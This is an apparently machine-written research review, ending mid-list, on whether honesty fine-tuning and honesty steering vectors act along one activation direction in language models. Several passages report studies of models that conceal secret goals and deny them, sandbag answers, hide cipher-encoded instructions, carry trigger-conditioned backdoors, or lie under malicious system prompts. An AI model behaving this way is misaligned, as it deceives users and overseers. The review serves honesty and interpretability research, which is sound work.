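# Does honesty fine-tuning act along one direction? Steering vectors as a test

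## Honesty fine-tuning, honesty steering and the single-direction claim

Honesty fine-tuning is further training of a language model's weights on examples of honest answers, usually to prompts that invite deception. Honesty steering has the same goal but leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the model's internal activations while the model runs. Although fine-tuning may change billions of weights, both methods can make a model lie less in situations unlike the examples used to develop them, so they may do much the same thing inside the model. Under the single-direction claim, a testable version of this idea, most of the behavioral effect of honesty fine-tuning comes from a shift along one direction in the space of the model's activations.

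Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, trained several of Anthropic's Claude models to confess. In one training example, the model plays a car-repair adviser whose system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) orders it to play down dangerous faults. When a user asks whether it has any deceptive directives, the model learns to say yes and describe them. In other examples, it admits to a lie it has just told. The researchers then tested the trained models in five settings outside the training data. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user hints at a harmful purpose. In another, a model follows instructions written in a simple cipher and denies knowing of them. Averaged over the five settings, the share of honest responses rose from 27 to 52 percent.

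Honesty fine-tuning can generalize even further from its training data. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short quiz exchanges in which the model answers a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. None of the exchanges involved hidden objectives. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal and orders to conceal it, and questioned it afterwards. The original model denied the goal every time. The fine-tuned model admitted it so reliably that the interrogation reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed goals and no false alarms. The training mainly changed what the model reported, since it still pursued the secret goal about as successfully as before.

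Two explanations fit both cases. Training may have strengthened one internal signal, roughly "report what you take to be true", that the model already had and that all these situations share. Or it may have changed many things at once, including how the model treats a system prompt, how it answers an accusation, and which words it tends to write after "yes". If the first explanation is right, an engineer can add the signal without training, and can check a trained model by reading one number per token. If the second is right, that check would miss most of the changes.

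### Honesty and accuracy

A model is honest when its statements match what it represents as true, and accurate when what it represents as true is true. For example, a model that represents the wrong date for an event and gives that date is honest but inaccurate, while one that represents the right date but gives another is accurate but dishonest.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction measurable. It records a model's belief B by asking neutral questions several times and discarding cases where the answers conflict, and a statement S by asking about the same fact under pressure to lie. The model lies if S ≠ B, and is inaccurate if B ≠ T, where T is the ground truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so a benchmark that only compares answers with the ground truth will make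 larger models look more honest than they are.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so an intervention that only makes a model evade questions will look like an improvement. Research groups also define lying slightly differently. Ren and colleagues require an intent to mislead, whereas Wang and colleagues count any statement the model believes to be false, even one the user asked for.

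### What fine-tuning and steering change

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-3 the vector has 12,288 entries, so the model's state at a token is a point in a 12,288-dimensional space, and a "direction" is an arrow in that space. Because each layer adds to the vector, all later layers also receive whatever an engineer adds at layer 20.

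Fine-tuning changes the weights, the matrices each layer uses to compute its activations. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. The rank is the inner dimension shared by B and A. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, training as few as 0.01 percent of the parameters. The rank limits the number of directions in which the correction can push that one matrix's output, but it doesn't limit the whole model to the same number once many matrices have their own corrections.

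To compare fine-tuning with steering, researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtract the original model's residual stream from the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and token. Steering adds a vector directly, while fine-tuning produces this difference, the fine-tuning shift, by changing the weights. Both are vectors in the same space.

### How to extract an honesty direction and add it

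The usual recipe compares a model with itself. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, apply it in a plain form:

1. Write n pairs of prompts. In each pair one prompt, x⁺, elicits honest behavior and the other, x⁻, dishonest behavior.
2. Run the unmodified model on both and record the residual stream a(x) at a chosen layer, at the last token.
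3. Subtract within each pair: Δᵢ = a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻). Whatever the two prompts have in common, such as their topic, should largely cancel.
4. Reduce the n differences to one vector v. The simplest way is to average them. Góral and colleagues take the first principal component instead, which is the axis along which the differences vary most, and point it toward the honest side.
5. While the model generates, replace the residual stream h at the chosen layer with h′ = h + αv.

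The vector v is a contrastive honesty direction, and α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes toward dishonesty.

Each step can be done in more than one way. Wang and colleagues built their honesty vector from one confession and one denial in answer to the same question, using activations at the last token in the middle layer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake at work and the affected user asks about it. They averaged activations over each whole response and used logistic regression to find the direction that best separates honest from dishonest responses. This direction was close to the difference of means. To make the steering strength easier to interpret, they scaled the vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap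 between the two classes.

Subtraction keeps every difference within a pair, including unintended ones. Herbster and colleagues use paired prompts that are identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. A vector from such pairs may capture honesty, obedience to an instruction to be honest, or a blend of the two.

Researchers choose the layer and strength by trial and error, and the result depends on the model. Using the best single layer they could find, Góral and colleagues raised Mistral-7B's honesty on MASK from 18.9 to 40.7 percent, but the same procedure lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's from 27.0 to 24.4 percent. The failure of one vector is therefore weak evidence that no vector would work.

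### Where the method came from

Later work still borrows the designs of two papers from 2023, but their numerical results are out of date because the models were small and weak by current standards.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) observed that Meta's LLaMA-7B gave false answers to questions whose correct answers could be decoded from its activations. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. For every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones using that head's output. The best classifier was 83.3 percent accurate. They then chose the 48 best heads and, at every generated token, shifted each head's output in the direction from its average on false answers to its average on true ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow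 instructions, this raised the main TruthfulQA score (the share of true answers times the share of informative ones) from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

A side experiment on LLaMA-7B bears on what "the" honesty direction could mean, because the classifier's direction, which best separated true from false, did little to make the model tell the truth. Shifting along it gave a score of 34.8, compared with 30.5 for no intervention and 31.2 for a random direction. Shifting along the line between the two averages gave 42.3.

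In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) moved the intervention to whole-layer representations and explicitly targeted honesty. They told a model to be honest or dishonest about true statements, recorded its activations through the response, and took the first principal component of the paired differences. They first flipped the sign of every other difference, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average, which would erase a shift shared by all the pairs. With the resulting "reading vector", they could distinguish honest from dishonest runs in over 90 percent of held-out examples. Adding the vector made the model honest in their demonstrations, and subtracting it made the model lie where it had been honest.

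A fixed reading vector raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's score on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA from 35.9 to 42.4 percent. A "contrast vector", which Zou and colleagues recomputed for every input by running the input under an honest and a dishonest prompt, raised it to 54.0 percent. The fixed vector's gain was a little over a third of the contrast vector's, and less than a fifth on the 7B model (3.1 points against 16.9). They also trained a LoRA adapter to reproduce the contrast vector's effect, a method they named LoRRA, which scored 47.5 percent on the 13B model. LoRRA explicitly uses a steering vector as its fine-tuning target, whereas ordinary honesty fine-tuning does not. When Ren and colleagues later tested LoRRA on MASK, it raised honesty by 6.6 points on Llama-2-7B and 13.1 on the 13B model, while a short instruction to be honest raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points.

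TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, so a higher score counts as a gain in honesty only if the model already represented the correct answers it had failed to give. Both groups argued that it did, because its activations predicted the correct answer more often than the model gave it.

Zou and colleagues also set out four kinds of test for a direction. It should correlate with the behavior, adding or subtracting it should change the behavior, removing it should damage the behavior, and putting it back should repair the damage. A direction that passes one test may fail another. In their experiments on utility (how good or bad a situation is), the direction that classified most accurately did almost nothing when they steered with it.

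### Four versions of the claim

"Fine-tuning acts along one direction" can mean several things. In what follows, δ(x, t) denotes the fine-tuning shift at token t of text x, at a fixed layer.

1. **The same vector added to every input.** δ(x, t) ≈ v, whatever the text.
2. **One direction, with a strength that depends on the input.** δ(x, t) ≈ s(x, t)·v, where s is a number that may be large for a tempting prompt and zero for a harmless one.
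3. **A few directions.** δ(x, t) ≈ s₁(x, t)·v₁ + … + sₖ(x, t)·vₖ, with k very small next to the thousands of dimensions available.
4. **No low-dimensional summary.** No small k will do.

Here ≈ means that replacing the real shift with the expression on the right keeps most of the gain in honesty. The definition uses behavior because a direction could account for most of the shift's length but none of the gain in honesty, for example if training also changed the model's tone. Version 1 (a constant vector) is a special case of version 2 (one direction with variable strength), which is a special case of version 3 (a few directions). The single-direction claim covers only versions 1 and 2.

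The best worked example of version 1 concerns risk-taking rather than honesty. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to prefer risky or safe options, using a rank-64 LoRA on a single layer, which could have used up to 64 directions. They recorded the vectors the adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along one line, with cosine similarities (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) close to 1 in absolute value. Because this comparison ignores sign and size, it establishes only version 2. The evidence for version 1 is that a single steering vector, trained from scratch and added just before the answer on every prompt, matched the LoRA's performance.

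They also found that conditional behavior does not rule out a constant vector. They studied a model trained to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One vector, added whether or not the trigger was present, reproduced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the training kind, apparently because the model's later layers made the behavior depend on the trigger. Neither the vector nor the LoRA passed the broader test, in which the model should report that it has a trigger. An honesty-trained model that confesses only when it has something to confess could likewise still fit version 1.

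Herbster and colleagues built version 2 as a steering method. For each token, they compute ρ, the activation's component along the honesty direction, and compare it with a threshold m halfway between honest and dishonest values. If ρ is below m, they add 2α(m − ρ) along the direction; otherwise they leave the activation unchanged. On Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, both this rule and a constant push recovered much of the honesty that a malicious system prompt had suppressed, but the constant push damaged general ability more. Fine-tuning that preserves general ability is perhaps more likely to resemble the selective rule, but this is a guess until someone measures s(x, t).

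A low-rank weight update can resemble version 2 without satisfying it. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct recovered 73 to 90 percent of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning tasks, mostly in mathematics. The adapter had roughly ten million trainable parameters, about 0.03 percent as many as full fine-tuning. A rank-1 update to one matrix needs only tens of thousands, so the adapter must have covered hundreds of matrices, each with its own direction. Attempts to steer with those directions were inconclusive.

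Two studies closer to honesty give hints about versions 3 and 4. In their 2023 work on truthfulness, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier orthogonal to the first. It still beat chance, which suggested to them that truth occupies a subspace with more than one dimension. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines the opposite of honesty training, in which several models were fine-tuned on wrong answers. The honest/dishonest distinction collapsed almost to a single dimension in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but spread over many in the Gemma-2 family. The paper's steering experiments did not establish whether this geometry drives the behavior. Still, the right version of the claim could differ between model families.

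### Whether there is a direction, and which one

People who ask whether honesty fine-tuning "is just" an honesty vector usually combine two questions. The first is whether the fine-tuning acts along any single direction. The second is whether that direction is the contrastive honesty direction, which is derived from paired prompts.

Steering vectors that point in very different directions can have the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with Gemma, one task taught the model what a code name such as "City 12345" stands for. One obvious candidate for the steering vector is the activation for the real thing minus the activation for the code name. This vector worked in early layers, and so did the one found by training, but the two had very low cosine similarity. Repeating the training from different random starts also produced vectors that worked but differed markedly from one another.

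Any one test gives limited evidence about whether honesty fine-tuning acts along a single direction. If an extracted honesty vector fails to reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, fine-tuning may still act along a different single direction. The same is true if the fine-tuning shift is at a wide angle to the extracted vector, and the two might even have the same effect. If adding the extracted vector makes the original model as honest as the fine-tuned one, that shows one way to make the model honest, but training may have done it another way.

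Testing whether fine-tuning acts along any single direction requires a vector that isn't derived from paired prompts. A researcher can average the fine-tuning shift, or use an optimizer to fit a vector that, when added to the original model, makes it imitate the fine-tuned one. If even the best fitted vector leaves the original model well short of matching the fine-tuned one, that is evidence against version 1 at that layer, whatever the honesty direction is.

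### Why the comparison needs held-out tasks

The natural measure is the share of gain recovered, which is the steered model's improvement over the original divided by the fine-tuned model's improvement. If fine-tuning raises honesty from 27 to 52 percent and a steering vector raises it from 27 to 42 percent, the vector has recovered 15 of the 25 points, or 60 percent.

The share of fine-tuning's gain that steering recovers can mislead badly when measured on the training distribution. In their work on inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues fine-tuned and steered LLaMA-7B using the same 5 percent of TruthfulQA questions. Its share of true answers rose from 31.6 percent to 47.1 with fine-tuning and 49.1 with steering, a recovery of 113 percent. However, the score that also requires informative answers was 36.1 for the fine-tuned model and 43.5 for the steered one, so the two methods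 reached similar rates of truth by different means. On three other datasets, steering brought gains of 1.5 to 4.7 points, but the comparison omits the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether the two methods also perform similarly there.

Confession data have the same problem. A model can fit thousands of examples of admitted deception equally well by learning to report what it represents as true or by learning to confess whenever asked, and a vector made from one confession and one denial might encode either habit. More questions about deceptive instructions would not distinguish these possibilities. That requires a held-out task whose domain and format appear in neither the fine-tuning data nor the data behind the vector, and which preferably includes cases where the model has nothing to confess. Li, Phuong and Tan tested such cases and found that when GPT-4.1 had no hidden goal, the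 fine-tuned model falsely confessed to having one at most 1 percent of the time.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues required held-out testing, so no technique could use labels or examples from the five test settings. They reasoned that honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers. The rule also helps distinguish honesty from accuracy, because a model that has seen no test material can't have learned the facts it now reports correctly. But test data can be held out to different degrees. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the confession data resemble MASK, one of the five settings, because both use a system prompt to give the model a role. Góral and colleagues chose their layer and strength using a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on the whole benchmark, so their gains come partly from questions they had used to tune the intervention.

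## Theory: when a weight update amounts to adding one vector

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices that multiply an input vector z. If fine-tuning changes such a matrix from W to W + ΔW, its output becomes

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz.

The term Wz is the original output, and ΔWz is what training added. Steering at the same point adds a fixed vector v instead, giving Wz + v. ΔW is also fixed once training ends, but ΔWz depends on z, so a fine-tuned matrix can add a different vector at every token of every prompt.

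*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this algebra to group weight training, LoRA and steering together. A linear layer computes Wz + c, where c is the bias, a constant that is zero in many models. Steering replaces c with c + v, so every steering vector is equivalent to a weight update that changes only the bias. Most weight updates have no equivalent steering vector.

Xu and colleagues also found that the three methods respond similarly to changes in strength. They trained each one on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to shift traits such as psychopathy and power-seeking, then scaled the result up and down. In every case, preference for the trait rose roughly linearly at small strengths and then flattened, while the ability to answer coherently peaked near zero strength. One formula fitted nearly all the curves (R² mostly above 0.95). This is weak evidence of a shared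 mechanism, because the formula has nine adjustable constants and two interventions can have the same curve while pushing in different directions.

On the psychopathy test, the original Gemma model scored 50 percent. Weight training and LoRA both raised the final score to 100 percent, and a steering vector trained with the same objective raised it to 97. A contrastive vector (the difference of means) raised it only to 53. For that trait, adding a constant vector could produce nearly all of the gain from weight training, but the contrastive method did not produce such a vector.

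### Rank-one updates, with numbers

The simplest weight update is ΔW = baᵀ, the product of a column b and a row aᵀ. It has rank one, and it gives

ΔWz = b(aᵀz).

Since aᵀz is a single number, the update always pushes along b, and only the strength depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes the update as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. At the output of that matrix, the update fits version 2 of the claim (one direction, variable strength). It fits version 1 (a constant vector) only if aᵀz hardly varies across inputs.

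Suppose b = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. There are three inputs, one from a prompt that tempts the model to lie and two from harmless prompts. A "steady" update has a = (0.1, 0, 0), so its strength is a tenth of the input's first entry. A "selective" update has a = (0, 1, 0), so its strength is the input's second entry.

| Input z | Shift from the steady update | Shift from the selective update |
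|---|---|---|
| Tempting: (10, 3, 0) | 1.0b = (2, 1, 2) | 3b = (6, 3, 6) |
| Harmless: (11, 0, 1) | 1.1b = (2.2, 1.1, 2.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmless: (9, 0, −1) | 0.9b = (1.8, 0.9, 1.8) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |

Both updates have the same average shift, so averaging gives the same steering vector for each. That vector closely reproduces the steady update, missing only 0.7 percent of the shifts' total squared length. It misses 67 percent for the selective update, because it shifts the tempting prompt only a third as far as training did and also shifts the harmless prompts, which training left unchanged.

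A common summary of such data is the share of squared length along the main direction. For shifts δ₁, …, δₙ and a direction u of length 1, the share is

Σ(uᵀδᵢ)² / Σ‖δᵢ‖²,

and the main direction is the u that makes this largest. Here it is 100 percent for both updates, because every shift lies along b. A high share therefore supports version 2 but can't establish version 1, which also requires the strengths to be similar.

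The share along b drops when an update has a second direction. Suppose the selective update also adds (2, −2, −1), a vector at right angles to b, scaled by the input's third entry. The three shifts become (6, 3, 6), (2, −2, −1) and (−2, 2, 1), with squared lengths of 81, 9 and 9, so the share of squared length along b falls to 81/99, or 82 percent. This figure doesn't measure how much of the gain in honesty comes from the shift along b.

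*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) extends this reasoning from one matrix to a LoRA spread over many layers. The paper multiplies the whole adapter by a strength s and approximates its effect on the residual stream by the part proportional to s. The omitted part grows with s², so the approximation is most reliable for weak adapters. The resulting vector still depends on the input. The single fixed vector that fits it best over a dataset, in the least-squares sense, is its average over that dataset. The mean squared error of this average is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the dataset and Q limits how fast the vector changes with the input.

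The bound gives a theoretical reason to test the vector on held-out tasks. In a narrow set of confession prompts, the inputs lie close together, so L is small and a constant vector may approximate the adapter well. L grows with a broader set of prompts, which weakens the guarantee even though the adapter is the same.

### Which matrix the update changes

In an attention layer, each token takes a weighted average of vectors supplied by the tokens before it and by itself. The query and key matrices determine the weights wᵢⱼ (how much token i draws on token j), the value matrix W_V determines what each token supplies, and the output matrix W_O carries the average into the residual stream. With a single attention head, token i receives Σⱼ wᵢⱼ W_O W_V zⱼ. A rank-one update baᵀ has a different effect in each place:

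- In the output matrix, it adds b times a number.
- In the value matrix, it adds W_O b times a number. This is again one fixed direction, though not b itself.
- In the query or key matrix, it changes the weights, which adds Σⱼ Δwᵢⱼ W_O W_V zⱼ. This is a mixture of whatever vectors the context supplies, so its direction changes with the context.

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, proves these results for linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax step. Value and output updates act along a fixed direction whatever the data, but any resemblance between query and key updates and steering depends on the model's inputs. In the paper's experiments, value and output updates produced shifts of exactly rank one, while query and key updates produced more scattered shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behavior. When all the attention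 matrices were trainable, the query and key changes still contributed meaningfully, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output changes.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) shows that low-rank updates to the query and key matrices change the attention score between tokens i and j by zᵢMzⱼᵀ/√d, where M is a fixed matrix and d is the vector's dimension, so the change depends on both tokens. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out that if the value vectors stay the same, the layer's output remains a weighted average of them, so no query or key update can introduce a direction that the context lacks.

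The value-matrix result is also weaker in ordinary models, which have many heads. Each head passes on its own slice of b, scaled by its own attention weights, so one rank-one value update can push in as many directions as there are heads. A rank-one update to the output matrix still pushes in one direction, because that matrix acts after the heads' results are combined.

The rest of a transformer block is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which typically computes W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h). It multiplies its input h by two matrices, W_g and W_u, applies a nonlinear function φ to the first result, multiplies the two results entry by entry (⊙), and multiplies the product by W_d. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare adding a small steering shift Δh to the MLP's input with making small changes to the three matrices. To first order, steering contributes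 W_gΔh where changing W_g contributes ΔW_g h, and the same holds for W_u. Steering the input produces no term that corresponds to the change in W_d, so they steer at the end of the block instead, where the shift can account for that change and for changes to attention.

Steering there, Adila and colleagues came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of full fine-tuning's accuracy, on average across tasks, while training 0.04 percent as many parameters. But because their method computes Δh from h, both the direction and the strength can vary with the input, so the result isn't strong support for the single-direction claim. They also show that even this flexible kind of steering differs from fine-tuning. A block adds its result F(x) to its input x. Fine-tuning F's output matrix can rescale F(x) without changing x, while linear steering after the block acts on the sum x + F(x) and can't easily treat the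 two parts differently.

This algebra does not imply that honesty fine-tuning acts along one direction. A typical adapter changes many matrices, with updates of rank well above one. If the shift still lies along a line, the cause must be the training data or the model's existing representations.

### The D-STEER derivation

One line of theory tries to supply such a reason from the training objective. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO in effect adds a single steering vector, and conclude that it changes how models behave but not what they believe. The derivation has four steps:

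1. The model gives each token y a score ⟨h, e_y⟩. This is the inner product of h, the final hidden state, with e_y, that token's output vector.
2. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so log π(y) = ⟨h, e_y⟩ − log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens.
3. Compare a preferred token y⁺ with a rejected token y⁻ after the same prompt. Z is the same for both and cancels, which leaves log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = ⟨h, v⟩, with v = e_y⁺ − e_y⁻.
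4. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(⟨h, v⟩ − r)), where σ is the logistic function, β a constant and r the same gap in the original model. Its gradient with respect to h is −βσ(−β(⟨h, v⟩ − r))·v. Everything in front of v is a number, so reducing the loss means moving h along v, whatever the prompt.

These steps are correct. The conclusion that DPO shifts all hidden states in roughly one direction needs three further premises.

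**The answers differ in one token.** Real answers have many tokens, and Jafari and colleagues note that the identity in step 3 holds exactly only at the first token where the two answers differ. Suppose the honest answer begins "Yes, I was told to" and the dishonest one "No, I have no". The model predicts the first word of both answers from the same hidden state, so Z cancels. From the second word on, it is continuing two different texts, so there are two hidden states and two values of Z, and the gap is no longer an inner product with one vector.

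**Every example has the same token pair.** A different pair gives a different v. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that the combined update lies in the span of all the pairs' vectors, and that it has low rank only if those vectors cluster around a few attributes. There is reason to doubt that they do for honesty. In the quiz data that Li, Phuong and Tan used on GPT-4.1, the model reports whether its previous answer was right. If it reports with "yes" or "no", honesty calls for "yes" after a right answer and "no" after a wrong one, so v points in opposite directions in the two cases. A single direction that stands for honesty in both cases has to act before the model chooses a word to report what it takes to be true, and the derivation covers only that choice of word.

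Training changes h by changing the weights. Suppose it changes only the last matrix that writes to h (ignoring the normalization before the output) and takes one gradient step on one example with input z. The update is ηk·vzᵀ, where η is the learning rate and k is the coefficient of v in the gradient with respect to h, with its sign reversed. This is a rank-one update with b = v and a = z. On a new input z′ it adds ηk(zᵀz′)v, so the direction is always v, and the strength depends on how closely z′ resembles z. Version 2 of the D-STEER picture therefore holds in this special case. With many examples, the update becomes a sum of terms kᵢvᵢzᵢᵀ, and its rank can grow with the number of distinct pairs.

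The gradient can vary even more at lower layers. Backpropagation computes the gradient at a middle layer by multiplying v by the derivative of h with respect to that layer's activations. This derivative varies between prompts because the layers in between are nonlinear, so the gradient at a middle layer can differ between prompts even for a single token pair. The argument also covers only one small step, while training takes many.

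Raina and colleagues also measured nearly parallel final-layer shifts in DPO-trained models. This is separate evidence, because the vector there is an average of measured shifts rather than the difference between two token vectors.

### The same derivation for supervised fine-tuning

Most honesty training uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected answer. It raises the probability of one example answer, token by token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the gradient of this loss at the score of token k as p_k − Q_k, where p_k is the model's probability for the token and Q_k is the target. In the standard case Q_k is 1 for the token y\* in the training answer and 0 for every other. Carrying this gradient back through the output vectors shows where training pushes h:

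−∇ₕL = e_y\* − Σₖ pₖeₖ.

The push is toward the target token's vector and away from the average of all token vectors, with each vector weighted by the probability the model currently gives its token. It therefore depends on both the target and what the model would otherwise have written.

If the model gives "yes" probability p and "no" the rest, and the training answer is "yes", the expression reduces to (1 − p)(e_yes − e_no). This is the D-STEER direction, with a strength that shrinks as the model learns, from 0.8 at p = 0.2 to 0.1 at p = 0.9. With a third option, the direction changes. If "yes" has probability 0.2, "no" 0.5 and "I" 0.3, the push is 0.8e_yes − 0.5e_no − 0.3e_I. Two prompts with the same training answer therefore receive different pushes if the model would have evaded the question on one and lied on the other.

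A hundred-token confession contributes a hundred such vectors, many of them for words such as "the" that have little to do with honesty. A token's vector is small when the model already predicts that token confidently. DPO also contributes a vector for each token. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), its gradient at each token of the preferred answer has the same form as in supervised training, multiplied by one factor for the whole pair. Neither objective singles out one direction for full-length answers, so the claim that supervised honesty training acts along a single direction is unproven and has to be tested by experiment.

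The derivation also treats the output vectors as fixed, as Raina and colleagues did in their experiments, but full fine-tuning usually changes them too. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that the gradient often keeps only 1 to 5 percent of its length when it passes from the scores back to h. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) points out that the rest still trains the output matrix. Some of what full fine-tuning teaches may therefore never appear as a shift in the residual stream.

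### Constant vectors can have input-dependent effects

A constant vector can produce conditional behavior, such as confessing only when there is something to confess, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, x), and the steering vector raises x by 2. The output stays at 0 if x was −5, rises from 0 to 1 if x was −1, and rises from 3 to 5 if x was 3.

Meral and colleagues consider an image-generating transformer in which image tokens attend to both text and image tokens, and add the same vector δ to the key of every text token. For image token i, with query qᵢ and head dimension d, this multiplies the odds of attending to text rather than image by exp(qᵢᵀδ/√d). If the exponent is 1, a token's attention to text rises from 10 percent to 23 percent, or from 50 percent to 73 percent. If the exponent is 0, its attention doesn't change. Because the query carries information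 about the prompt, the same δ has a different effect on each prompt.

This mechanism can account for large gains. Meral and colleagues took six image models improved by reinforcement learning and tried to reproduce the gains by adding vectors to the original models, using the same vectors for every prompt. The vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the improvement, even when the task was to draw words specified in the prompt. When the researchers made the image tokens of one steered model attend to the unsteered text keys and values, it kept only 20.5 percent of its gain in drawing words. The experiments did not test honesty. They also used separate vectors at every block, so they support adding a constant at each layer, not one vector in total.

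Wang and colleagues found signs of a similar process in the Gemma language model that took risks only after a trigger. Their constant vector seems to alter the last token's queries so that they match the trigger when it is present. When the researchers restored the original queries in all later layers, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary.

How scattered the fine-tuning shift looks may therefore depend on the layer where a researcher measures it. A constant push at layer 15 may have spread into many directions by layer 30, so a scattered shift at layer 30 is not evidence against version 1 at layer 15.

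### Many neurons can write one direction

The number of neurons whose activations change also doesn't determine how many directions the MLP's output shifts in. Each neuron i has an activation mᵢ that scales a fixed output vector vᵢ, and the MLP adds the sum Σmᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. Fine-tuning may slightly alter thousands of activations, but the net shift still lies along a line if the changes add up along one direction and cancel in the others. A change in just two neurons can shift the output in two directions if their output vectors point in different directions.

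*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) gives a measured example from toxic language rather than honesty. It found that most of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from small changes across most of the MLP neurons. An earlier explanation had attributed the reduction to the quieting of a few "toxic" neurons. But when Yang and colleagues set the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity direction to their post-DPO activations, they reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction across four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons moved the residual stream away from the toxicity direction and the others moved it toward that direction, for a net reduction.

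Although DPO's effect is spread across many neurons, Yang and colleagues achieved between 50 percent (Mistral-7B) and 94 percent (Gemma-2-2B) of its reduction in toxicity by subtracting a single vector, the toxicity direction, from the original models' final-layer residual stream. They had found this direction by training a classifier on labeled comments, so the remaining gap could mean that DPO uses more than one direction or that the classifier's direction was not the best one.

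## Evidence on whether honesty has one direction to compare with

The toxicity classifier may simply have found a poor direction, and measuring honesty fine-tuning against an extracted honesty vector carries the same risk. For example, a vector made from true and false trivia may represent only factual correctness, which would make it a poor comparison for a model trained to confess.

### General and specific truth directions

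The standard tool for finding such directions is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is a direction in activation space. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on many kinds of truth and falsehood to see which directions carry over from one kind to another. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

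Five of their datasets contain plain claims: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Two more separate truth from things that usually accompany it:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model answers a science or mathematics question on its own. It then gets the question again from a self-described expert who prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the expert's answer, that counts as a lie. The matching honest case has the same question and the same expert, who now prefers the model's original answer.
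- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person. A true statement now breaks the rules of the game, so Ying and colleagues label it as the lie.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of claim also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary claims, so it tended to rank dishonest examples above honest ones.

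A general truth direction exists, but training a probe on a single domain doesn't find it. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on data from all the domains together, it did about as well in each domain as the best specialized probe.

To separate general from specific directions, they used a procedure called stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection):

1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction to length 1. Call it u.
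2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing h with h − (uᵀh)u, which has no component along u.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Each round yields another general direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
4. After removing the general directions, train a probe on one domain alone. It has to rely on information peculiar to that domain.

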